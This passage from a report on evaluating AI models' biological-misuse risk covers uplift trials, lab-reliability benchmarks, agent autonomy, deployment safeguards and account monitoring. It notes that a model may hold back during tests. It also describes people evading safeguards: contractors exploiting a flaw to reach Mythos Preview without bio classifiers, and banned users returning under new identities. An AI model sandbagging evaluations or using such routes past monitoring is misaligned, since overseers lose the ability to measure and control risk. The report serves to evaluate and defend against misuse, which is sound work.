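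The remaining dispute is mostly about which skills an attack would require. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If that is right, a few months of practice removes much of the protection that lack of skill provides, with or without AI. If success instead depends on diagnosing unfamiliar failures, Imperiale's point about delicate experiments is stronger, and an assistant could matter a great deal by supplying judgement that takes years to acquire. No public trial has tested novices on that kind of problem at the bench. The Active Site tasks used well-documented techniques and were not connected into one project, so participants never had to trace a failure back through several earlier stages.

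### Plans for another trial

Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the trial. It has given no date, and no results from a repeat appear to have been published by early November 2026. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the Financial Times, in the report The Irish Times carried in September, that detecting a jump in biological capability typically requires "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Cyber capabilities are easier to track because testers can measure them on a computer.

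Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, describes the practical obstacles in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, between his figures of $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks. He thinks finding skilled staff is harder than finding the money, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

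Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks to test models released in between. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. It can do so for a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. He also warns that trials may underestimate the real effect, because participants are slow to learn how to use the models and other companies may take months to build tools on top of them. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder to run, because suitable participants are scarce and researchers would have to define success for work that nobody has done before.

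A repeat of the trial at its original size could detect a large jump in uplift but not a gradual rise. Forecasters who knew the 2025 results gave a median prediction that 7% of the assisted group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, confirming that difference would take more than 60,000 people in each group. Righetti mentions an uplift of 15 percentage points as a result that would help clarify the policy implications, and detecting it would take about 80 people in each group.

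In a repeat trial, researchers could learn more from the same number of people by recording progress at every step, as they did in the first trial, and by reading participants' notebooks before deciding where they failed. A third group using the 2025 models would show how much of any improvement came from newer models and how much from people getting better at using models. Righetti says adding a model is straightforward once participants are in place, though each extra group leaves fewer people in the others unless the trial grows. The DNA task would also need a new version, because the published reanalysis includes the solution to its planning stage, which anyone in the internet group could look up.

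## Reliable help and independent action in the laboratory

Tests made up of separate questions miss two properties that matter in a project as long as the eight-week laboratory trial. Reliability is whether an assistant's help stays correct throughout, which includes noticing errors, expressing doubt and choosing the next step. Independent action is how much of the work the system does itself, through software and robots. An assistant can have one without the other, since a chatbot may give good advice for months without handling a sample, and an agent may run a whole experiment and misread the result.

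### How errors add up

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time at each step, and a project has 20 steps that all have to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through the project is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The calculation assumes that nobody catches a mistake. If the assistant or its user detects and repairs a share r of the errors before they do any damage, the chance for n steps with accuracy p becomes:

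P = (p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |

Suppose a task has 20 steps and all of them must be right. An assistant that gets 95% of steps right and then repairs four in five of its errors has about an 82% chance of finishing, the same as one that gets 99% right and never checks its work. But if the first assistant's checking also turns 2% of its correct steps into errors, its chance falls to about 56%.

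The project also takes longer when the user notices errors late. If each mistake shows up at once and the user repeats only that step, the project takes about 21 steps on average. If mistakes show up only at the end and the user has to start again, it takes about 56. Experts can often spot a bad step early, but the novices whose transcripts Rodriguez and colleagues studied often could not.

Real errors tend to cluster, so more projects can succeed at the same accuracy per step. An assistant that gets every step right in 19 out of 20 projects, and every step wrong in the other, also has 95% accuracy per step, but 95% of its projects succeed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a test that shows some clustering. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 99 questions about real, noisy biological data and ran each question five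 times. On the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, the model nearly always got either all five attempts right or none. On the other 23, it averaged about 30%, usually getting one or two of the five attempts right.

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can ask the model several times, and has reason to doubt the answers if they disagree. Five matching answers are less informative than they look, because the model may be consistently wrong. Anthropic had the model do this analysis of its own consistency, so an outside check would be useful.

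### Reading raw data

An assistant must read the results correctly before it can notice that an experiment has gone wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. Older benchmarks often use images chosen for scientific papers, which OpenAI argues may lack the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

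OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, agents receive microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. They must interpret the data, find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. With a high allowance for reasoning, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

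The gain is large, but the remaining errors are the kind that could derail a project. In one task, Astra correctly separated two patterns in the data but matched them to the wrong samples and picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies. Its total was about 12% too high, which understates how many it misjudged because the two mistakes partly cancelled out.

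OpenAI cautions that a higher score does not mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. The company built the test and sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published later that month, promotes the newer Astra as the world's best model for scientists.

### Choosing the next experiment

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested how well AI agents choose the next step once a result is understood, using 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The test, which their company Gamow Labs published in September, is unrelated to FutureHouse's older multiple-choice LAB-Bench. For each decision, an agent receives the records the laboratory had at the time and has to commit to a next step. Graders then check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what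 the laboratory decided.

| Agent | Criteria passed | 95% interval | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% | 35 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% | 14 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% | 4.5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% | 13 minutes |

The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify what something was, but 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The agents also tended to fail the same criteria. There were 182 criteria, out of 406, that none of the five agents passed, so consulting a second model would often not have helped.

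In one task, a compound that kills cells had switched on a signal inside them, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues told Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate, it met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4. They gave Astra similar one-sentence hints for four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and it made the right decision each time.

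Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That is plausible, but they ran each hinted task only once and report no repeat runs without the hint. Because they chose tasks that Astra had failed, it might have passed some of them on a second try without the hint. If the conclusion holds, it matters for misuse because the same model would plan better for a trained biologist, who could supply such a hint, than for a novice, who usually could not.

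The score of 41% also can't be read as the share of ordinary laboratory decisions that agents get right, because Gamow Labs reworked tasks that a model could pass too easily, which lowers the scores. The laboratory's own decision may not have been the best available, and the article gives no scores for human biologists on the same tasks. The company also offers to produce more such tasks for AI developers, so it benefits if models look weak at something its data could help improve.

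OpenAI's Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, rather than how well it makes choices. According to Turner, it uses 21 results from seven academics, and the model answers with a probability. A researcher could use good estimates to drop weak ideas before spending weeks on them.

Probabilities also let evaluators check whether a model's confidence is justified. About 80% of the hypotheses that a well-calibrated model rates 80% likely should turn out to be supported. But 21 results are very few for this purpose. If a model predicted 15 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, so it might be no more accurate than a coin toss. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, and outsiders cannot repeat it while the data stay private.

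### Originality

OpenAI also uses an internal test called EUREKA-Bench, which requires a model to invent and implement new methods for making predictions in computational biology. The test scores each method's accuracy on data held back from the model and grades its novelty separately. This is sensible because a model can get accurate results by copying a known method, or invent a method that doesn't work. OpenAI is concerned that scientific creativity could create ways to cause harm that are hard to anticipate.

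Two experts in pandemic science also questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without refusals, to see whether it would suggest dangerous ideas in response to open-ended prompts. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways, according to the system card, which Turner quotes. This evidence is limited because it comes from two people and one unpublished exercise. The model may also have held back, as Thezvi suspects it does in tests.

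### Agents that do the work

*ABC-Bench*, from SecureBio, measures what agents can do with software and laboratory automation. It has three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence, writing a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out such a joining reaction, and solving a dual-use design problem with no published solution. A computer marks the answers and gives partial credit. The evaluators ran each of eight models ten times.

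For comparison, they recruited biologists with PhDs or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of programming in Python. The experts worked without AI for up to five hours per task, and spent 175 hours in total. The table gives average scores for five of the models and for the experts.

| | DNA design | Robot program | Dual-use design problem |
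|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused over half) | 90% | Refused all |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% | Refused all |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% | 44% |
| Human experts | 33% | 20% | 22% |

The scores leave out refused attempts, so a refusal doesn't lower a model's average. The models did best on problems with published instructions and worst on the problem that required a new idea, which fits the weakness the pandemic experts described.

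The human scores probably understate what biologists can do. Several experts lost marks through programming errors, and biologists would normally do the design tasks with ready-made software or by hand. The experts' scores also varied so widely that Kimi K2.5 ranked only at the 58th percentile among them on DNA design, despite scoring more than twice their average. So *ABC-Bench* shows that agents can outperform most of these experts on tasks posed as coding problems, but not that they can do so in a laboratory.

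The team also had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a real robot. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts to join harmless pieces of DNA worked. A person photographed the robot's work surface, told the model where the materials were and passed on error messages when a program would not start. The model usually fixed those errors in one revision. Once a program started, nobody had to change it.

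Relaying an error message takes far less skill than writing the program, so the model did most of the technical work in this step. But the human assistant had suitable materials and the kit's instructions, and the step was a standard procedure that makes up a small part of a real project.

### Protein design with and without specialist tools

SecureBio also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could design proteins with biological AI tools, and whether it could train such tools from published descriptions. Tests like these check whether an agent lets non-specialists use design programs.

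Newer models may need these programs less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the GPT-6 family can design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and general-purpose code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets, although specialist models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. Predicting a protein's full structure remained a weakness.

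If these results hold up outside the company, an evaluation that counts only successful use of design programs will underestimate a model that can work without them. Controls on the programs would also become less effective. Evaluators can address the measurement problem by setting a design goal, letting the agent choose how to reach it, and then repeating the task without the specialist programs.

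### What GPT-5 and people did at Ginkgo

The largest public example of independent action is an experiment that OpenAI ran with Ginkgo Bioworks, which operates an automated cloud laboratory. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. OpenAI says the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds.

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, about 40% less than the previous record of $698. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes who did what.

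| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the goal | People at OpenAI and Ginkgo |
| Setting limits on the experiments | People |
| Designing the mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Checking that a design was physically possible | Validation software |
| Running the tests | Ginkgo's automated laboratory |
| Improving the DNA template and cell extract | Ginkgo's team |

GPT-5's share of the saving is hard to determine. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the model gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's team also improved two of the main ingredients at that time. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the previous record, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had proposed one of the key cost-saving substitutions before it had access to Jewett's paper.

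The experiment is better evidence of reliability than of originality. GPT-5 designed 480 plates, the trays that hold many small tests, and the team later found basic design flaws in only two. In one, a units error in the model's code left out most of the ingredients. But the 0.4% error rate reflects both GPT-5 and the validation software, which, according to The Decoder, checked every design before the robots received it. Nobody can tell how often the model alone was wrong without knowing how many designs the software rejected.

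The task also suited automation unusually well. The protein glows green, a signal that Scientific American calls fast and unambiguous. A model can correct itself over six rounds when every failure is visible and thousands of tests run in parallel. It would have far fewer chances in a project that gives one unclear result after three weeks.

### Simulated and real laboratories

Evaluators can use simulations to test models on longer projects without using up materials or creating anything dangerous. For the GPT-6.2 system card, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of the results. Turner quotes the card's account of the task, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data,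 with no guidance after the start.

This is the only one of the tests that covers both properties at once for a biological project of this length. OpenAI has not set a level at which the result would cause concern. The simulation also assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, so it provides little evidence about what someone could do with basic equipment.

A simulator can reproduce only the failures its designers thought to include. The AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a test from November 2026, shows how much this can matter. Its team connected seven models to two automated chemistry laboratories and completed 4,079 real experiments. As DeepTech reports, GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 for optimising mixtures in simulation but 16.5 with real equipment. On the hardest type of mixture, none of the 54 real runs met the strict target.

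A model can also do better with a real robot than in simulation, as o4-mini did in *ABC-Bench*. The evaluators suspect that it did not always use the simulator to check its program, whereas the person at the real robot kept sending back errors until the program started. Simulated results may therefore understate what a model can do with a real robot if it didn't check its work, or overstate it if the simulator left out the hard parts.

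Testing with harmless organisms also limits the conclusions. As with the stand-ins in written tests, success may not carry over to a dangerous organism, which may behave differently and require special containment. A dangerous organism may also trigger a model's safeguards when a harmless one would not. Success with the harmless organism shows that the model can handle the techniques common to both, but specialists still have to judge how much of the remaining work is different.

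### Whether robots remove the hands-on barrier

The argument that novices cannot do serious biology rests partly on their lack of manual skill and tacit knowledge. A robot that measures liquids accurately reduces the need for manual skill. If an AI agent also writes and corrects the robot's program, the user does not need to know how to program. Cloud laboratories could also remove the need to own the equipment.

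Someone still has to prepare materials, deal with broken equipment and notice when a sample looks wrong. In R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory software company Benchling, divides experiments into rough thirds: work repetitive enough to automate in-house, work that makes sense to send to a contractor, and one-off work that may never repay the cost of automation. Benchling sells software for connecting these kinds of work, so Singhal has a commercial interest in this description, but his point about cost is reasonable. A small group attempting something once would have little reason to automate all of it. Agents would help such a group most if its project used procedures that commercial laboratories already automate.

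Using a commercial laboratory also gives another organisation the chance to check the order. The hands-on barrier may therefore weaken while the laboratory's controls on customers and experiments become more important. An attacker with a private robot would avoid those controls, but would have to buy, set up and maintain the equipment.

Legitimate researchers want the same improvements. Better error recovery would save the student with the failing bacteria weeks of work. Cheaper protein production helps laboratories that make medicines or diagnostic tests, and robots free trained staff from repetitive work. *ABC-Bench* recommends restricting the ability tested by its dual-use problem for everyone, but suggests graded access to DNA design and robot control. That approach works only where evaluators can separate the dangerous ability from the useful one, which is easier for a single task than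 for general skills such as troubleshooting.

### Measuring independence and recovery

Evaluators could report the number of human interventions per completed task. The count should include interventions during failed attempts, or it will reward a system that gives up early. Suppose systems A and B each make ten attempts. A gets two interventions per attempt and completes two tasks, while B gets five per attempt and completes eight. A needs ten interventions per completed task and B needs about six, although A gets less help on each attempt.

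The type of help matters as much as the amount. Refilling a tray, copying an error message and replacing a flawed experimental plan would each count as one intervention, but they require very different levels of skill. Evaluators should record what the person did, how long it took and what training it required. In the Ginkgo experiment, a few decisions by experts may have contributed more than hours of routine work.

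To measure recovery, testers can introduce a fault without telling the agent, then record whether it notices the fault, finds the cause and still reaches the goal. AISLE did this by making a robot measure liquids slightly inaccurately partway through a run. The agents got back to the target in 12 of 20 affected runs (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%). Gemini had the best score for optimising real mixtures but did not recover in any of its three runs. Three runs are too few to show that it recovers badly, but they suggest that evaluators should measure recovery separately from ordinary performance.

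The records of individual runs explain some of the failures. Claude retested an old mixture, got a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to noise and never recovered. Both agents would have passed a test that checked only whether they noticed the inconsistency. Evaluators should score detection, diagnosis and repair separately, and record how much time and material the agent used before it recovered.

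Evaluators could also look for the lowest level of user skill at which a project succeeds. They would give the same project to people with different training, with and without the assistant. Here are some invented results:

| User | Success without the assistant | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| No laboratory training | 0% | 5% |
| One university laboratory course | 5% | 35% |
| Biologist from another specialism | 40% | 75% |

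If the evaluators require a 30% success rate, the assistant has lowered the skill needed from that of a trained biologist to that of someone who has taken one course. If they require 50%, it has made the project feasible only for the biologist. Because the conclusion depends so much on the cut-off, reports should include the whole table.

Developers could limit the cost of such trials by using simulations to find the steps where people with little training get stuck, then running physical trials of only those steps. They would need to repeat the trials when a new model or robot takes over a step, because people who could not do that step may no longer have to.

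## Testing a deployment as a whole

A company that releases a biology assistant decides which model to use, who gets access, which filters and tools surround the model, and how staff watch for abuse. Misuse potential is the harm that a deployed system could contribute to, given its likely users, its safeguards and the remaining barriers outside it. The same model can therefore have different misuse potential in different products. For example, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights but refuse at very different rates.

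### One model, several deployments

Companies commonly offer a model through public chat, an API or trusted access. In public chat, the company writes the system prompt and runs the filters, but it knows little about its users. With API access, outside developers build the model into their own software, using their own system prompts and tools. They may serve thousands of people through one account, so the company may know the developer but not the person asking. Trusted access places fewer restrictions on vetted users than on the public. The company knows who these users are, and many of them can already do skilled laboratory work.

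Results from testing the public chat can be badly wrong for the other two. Any developer with programming access can write a new system prompt, and RefusalBench showed that doing so can greatly change a model's refusal rate.

Misuse potential depends on both the number of users and the strength of the safeguards. Suppose a public chat has ten users who intend harm, and it raises each one's chance of completing some necessary task by 2 percentage points. The expected number of extra successes is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. A less restricted trusted-access programme might raise a misuser's chance by 20 points but have only a one-in-ten chance of including a misuser. Its expected number would be 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, a tenth of the public chat's. If careless vetting let in two misusers, the figure would be 0.4, twice the public chat's.

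Companies can also overlook an access path because they don't think of it as a product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes platforms on which contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its risk report. After taking them into account, it raised its assessment of the risk that the same models posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

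### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

In June 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made seven recommendations for judging safeguards against biological misuse. It organised them around four principles.

| Principle | What companies should do | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk and with false positives on benign prompts. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. | 1–2 |
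| The deployment environment | Report on each major deployment, not once per model. | 3 |
| Safeguards that change over time | Specify how requirements tighten as uplift grows within a capability tier. Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings. | 4–5 |
| Legitimate science | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models improve, and add oversight where it relaxes the model's restrictions. | 6–7 |

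The principle about changing safeguards addresses a gap in current safety policies. OpenAI has classed several successive models as High in biology, and a policy with one set of requirements for that tier would require the same safeguards for the first as for the latest. GovAI's proposal would require the company to state in advance what extra protection a stronger model within the tier needs.

GovAI says its recommendations are not a complete roadmap, partly because current evaluations leave out access controls and monitoring after release. These safeguards are also less established. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) found automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in all its member companies' safety frameworks, but only some of the frameworks mentioned monitoring a user's behaviour over time. The Forum still listed identity checks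 as experimental or proposed.

GovAI also sketches how evaluators could combine results from every layer into composite "safeguard levels" to indicate whether a deployment is adequate against a particular kind of attacker. A composite would be easier to use in a policy than a dozen separate rates, but it could hide the same trade-offs that a single refusal rate does. A deployment with excellent filters and no monitoring might get the same average as one that is fairly good at both, although a patient attacker would find the first much easier to get past.

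Multiplying the layers' miss rates together can also mislead, because the layers may fail on the same projects. The Frontier Model Forum wants layers whose failures are uncorrelated. If a filter misses 10% of hazardous projects and monitoring independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. But if both systems look for the same alarming words, they may miss the same 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. To find out how much the failures overlap, evaluators have to run the same simulated projects through both layers and count how many get past both.

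### How to test monitoring

A filter checks one message or answer, while account monitoring looks for patterns in a user's activity over days or weeks. Monitoring may therefore reveal a project whose individual questions all look ordinary. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes five steps: detecting concerning activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone where the evidence allows, banning the accounts involved, and using the findings to strengthen defences.

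To test such a system, evaluators could run simulated misuse projects from ordinary-looking accounts, spread over several weeks and mixed with innocent work. The investigators should know that tests happen but not when, or which accounts belong to testers. Evaluators would also need a safe subject, so they could choose a harmless topic and have the company treat it as restricted during the test, much as *The Jailbreak Tax* set models up to refuse harmless questions. This would test whether the system can connect scattered signals and get them to an investigator, but specialists would have to review separately whether it recognises real hazards.

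The obvious measure is the share of simulated projects that monitoring detects. A small test gives an uncertain estimate of this share. If investigators catch 18 of 20 projects, the 95% confidence interval is about 68–99%. If they catch 90 of 100, it narrows to about 82–95%.

A detection rate also needs a time attached. Imagine that each project lasts 30 days and that the assistant's help arrives evenly over that period:

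| | Share of projects caught | Day of detection | Share of all help prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 90% | 20 | 0.90 × 10/30 = 30% |
| Monitor B | 70% | 2 | 0.70 × 28/30 ≈ 65% |

Monitor A has the better detection rate but prevents less than half as much help as the other monitor. Evaluators should report what share of projects the company had caught by each day, and how much of the useful material the user had already received.

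The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for work outside their assignments. This access remained available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about the access, but it learned from an outside tip. Reporting only the 90 minutes would leave out how long the access went undetected.

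In another case, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers had kept the researcher on weaker models, and Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited. The classifiers apparently reduced the damage, while another layer of protection was slow. But the estimate came from the company's own investigation, and nobody can observe how far the same researcher would have got without Claude.

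Evaluators should also check whether banned users can return. In a third case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, but the operator later regained access under new identities. A test could record how many banned testers regain access and how long they keep it before someone notices.

The remaining measure is the false-alarm rate. Evaluators need a large sample of innocent accounts to estimate it, including many that belong to biologists. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 randomly chosen innocent accounts with no alarms.

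### A thousand innocent users for nine misusers

Even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people when misuse is rare. For example, if ten of a service's 1,000,000 users are misusers, a monitor that detects 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag about nine misusers and 1,000 innocent users.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 10 | 9 |
| Innocent users | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

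Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers. For half of them to belong to misusers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. To confirm such a rate, evaluators would need to test about 330,000 innocent accounts and see no false alarms.

The false-alarm rate is probably also much higher among biologists than the 0.1% average. If 20,000 of the million users work in biology and nearly all the false alarms fall on them, about 5% of the biologists get flagged. Over a year, about 12,000 innocent users will be flagged at least once if the 0.1% is a monthly rate and the alarms fall at random.

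The harm these errors cause depends on how the company responds to a flag. If it automatically bans every flagged account, it bans about 110 innocent people for every misuser. If an investigator instead spends two hours reviewing each account, the thousand accounts take about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person. Suppose the investigators clear 95% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clear one of the nine misusers. About 50 innocent users and eight misusers remain, so about one in seven of the remaining accounts belongs to a misuser. This is much better than before the review, but the company still needs more evidence before it accuses anyone.

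Anthropic's published figures show how hard it is to tell which users are innocent. Over 30 days of activity, Anthropic identified about 35 distinct research efforts of potential concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. It could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm. Without knowing their intent, nobody can calculate what share of the flags were correct. The count also excludes any misuse that Anthropic missed. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using simulated projects, because they know how many there are and what each one is for.

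Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases it published, although it was uncertain whether the research was malicious. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that the company suspected each researcher either of having ties to the government or military of a country the company doesn't serve, or of deliberately concealing their location and identity. These suspicions can justify a ban under the terms of service even if the research wasn't malicious. A company that reports bans as evidence of successful monitoring should therefore say which rule each user broke.

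### Trusted access

Trusted access changes the base-rate problem because the company knows its users. In a programme with 2,000 vetted scientists, a monitor might flag 5% of them, or 100 people, because their ordinary work may look alarming. The company can ask each one's institution about the project, which it could hardly do for anonymous members of the public.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that companies choose between blanket restrictions, which stifle useful work, and permissive policies, which enable misuse. It proposes sorting dual-use material into categories and giving users access according to their authorisation. The paper presents its framework as a first step, and its method of classifying content is still theoretical.

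Companies have begun to restrict some functions. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic's most capable model did not offer protein design and some other research biology for general use in August 2026. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for a national standard that would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, who wants only trusted researchers to have tools at this level.

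In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND cites controls on human genome data as a precedent. Researchers already apply for access to data that could compromise people's privacy, and these controls have not ended genome research. Genome data may be an easier case, since the holder of a dataset can define what it is protecting, while the dangerous part of a biology assistant may be a general skill such as troubleshooting.

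Restricting specialist design tools in this way also has practical drawbacks. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) concludes that managed access is probably not the most appropriate control for current tools. Academic groups write many of them and could not afford to run a vetting system, and the controls would hinder other developers who want to improve the tools. This objection is much weaker for a large AI company that already has accounts, identity records and staff. Restricting one tool may also achieve less than it seems to, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of it.

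Evaluators can test how a company vets applicants for trusted access. They could submit false but plausible applications and count the approvals, then submit genuine ones from small laboratories and record how many the company rejects or delays. After approval, they could check whether someone outside the project can use the account and whether anyone notices when the work drifts far from the stated purpose. GovAI's call for compensating oversight implies tests of this kind, because refusals offer less protection in a trusted-access version of the model.

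### The barriers outside the assistant

A safeguard on an assistant is one barrier among several. In August 2026 RAND (2026) published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, with Guerra as lead author. The strategy has nine parts:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through managed access and safeguards for open models.
- One expands the screening of products and customers for biological materials that could go into a weapon.
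- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments.
- Three deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks.

The best defence varies with the attacker. A lone person with few resources may fail when a supplier refuses an order or an assistant refuses a question. A state programme can work around such controls, so RAND proposes raising the programme's expected costs and its chance of getting caught. Guerra says model safeguards alone would not slow a sophisticated state. A developer that measures how well its filters stop novices therefore learns very little about the threat from states.

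Synthesis screening is an outside barrier that can limit the effect of uplift. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. If someone needs such an order and no supplier will fill it, a trial could correctly find that an assistant greatly improves the person's planning even though the chance of a successful attack is unchanged.

That reasoning holds only while the obstacle stays in place. In a podcast that RAND (2026) released in October, Guerra says AI could add to the danger in three ways: by making a weapon easier to acquire, by helping someone get around biosecurity controls, or by enabling designs that do not exist in nature. An assistant that helped someone get around the controls would weaken the obstacle that was supposed to make its other help harmless. Evaluators who rely on screening should therefore ask the organisations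 that run it to check whether the assistant makes their controls less effective, and keep the methods confidential.

A deployment can also strengthen an outside barrier. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists screening metadata or audit logs before DNA synthesis among its priorities. A supplier with a verifiable record of how a customer produced a design would have more information than the sequence alone provides.

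Some patterns appear only when organisations combine what they know. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, summarising RAND's findings, says a person might question several models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different vendors. Each signal could look innocent to the organisation that received it. No single company can test for this, and pooling records would bring back the base-rate problem on a larger scale. The pooled records would also contain private details about many honest scientists. A sensible trial would begin with simulated records and measure how many extra cases pooling catches for each extra innocent person it flags.

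RAND designed the strategy for catastrophes at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, so its priorities may not suit smaller attacks.

### A test plan for an invented assistant

A hypothetical company plans two versions of one assistant. The public version is a chat assistant for a million users. The laboratory version, for 2,000 vetted scientists, refuses fewer requests and can run design software. The company worries about a novice working alone with the public version and a trained person gaining access to the laboratory version under false pretences. Before testing begins, it writes down the following plan, including the results that would change its decision. The rows follow the chain of claims from knowledge to risk.

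| Claim | Measure | Comparison | Result that would change the decision | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Score of an unrestricted version on troubleshooting and on predicting unpublished results | Experts with internet access | A score clearly below the experts' after thorough elicitation would let the company skip human trials | Whether the model held back |
| Delivery | Usable restricted content that testers obtain; false applications approved; simulated misuse detected | The unrestricted version, and the same tests on each access path | Testers obtain usable content for 5% of requests or more, vetting approves 5% of false applications or more, or monitoring misses over a quarter of the simulated projects | Methods that nobody tried |
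| Task success | Share of people who complete a harmless laboratory project, and their time | Similar people with the internet but no AI, and others with the best open-weight model | For the public version, the trial cannot rule out a gain of 10 points | Effects on people with more time or determination |
| Relevance | Specialists' judgement of where each kind of attacker gets stuck | A second panel that works separately | The trial left out a likely obstacle | Routes that neither panel considered |
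| Risk | Estimated number of attackers, chance of success and severity | The same estimate with an outside barrier removed | Release is acceptable only if that barrier holds | The true probability of an attack |

The group with an open-weight model shows how much withholding the new assistant would prevent, and the group without AI shows how much AI as a whole has added.

For example, the unrestricted version might score 58% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 22% for the experts. The company couldn't rule out danger with a score that high, so it would go ahead with the other tests.

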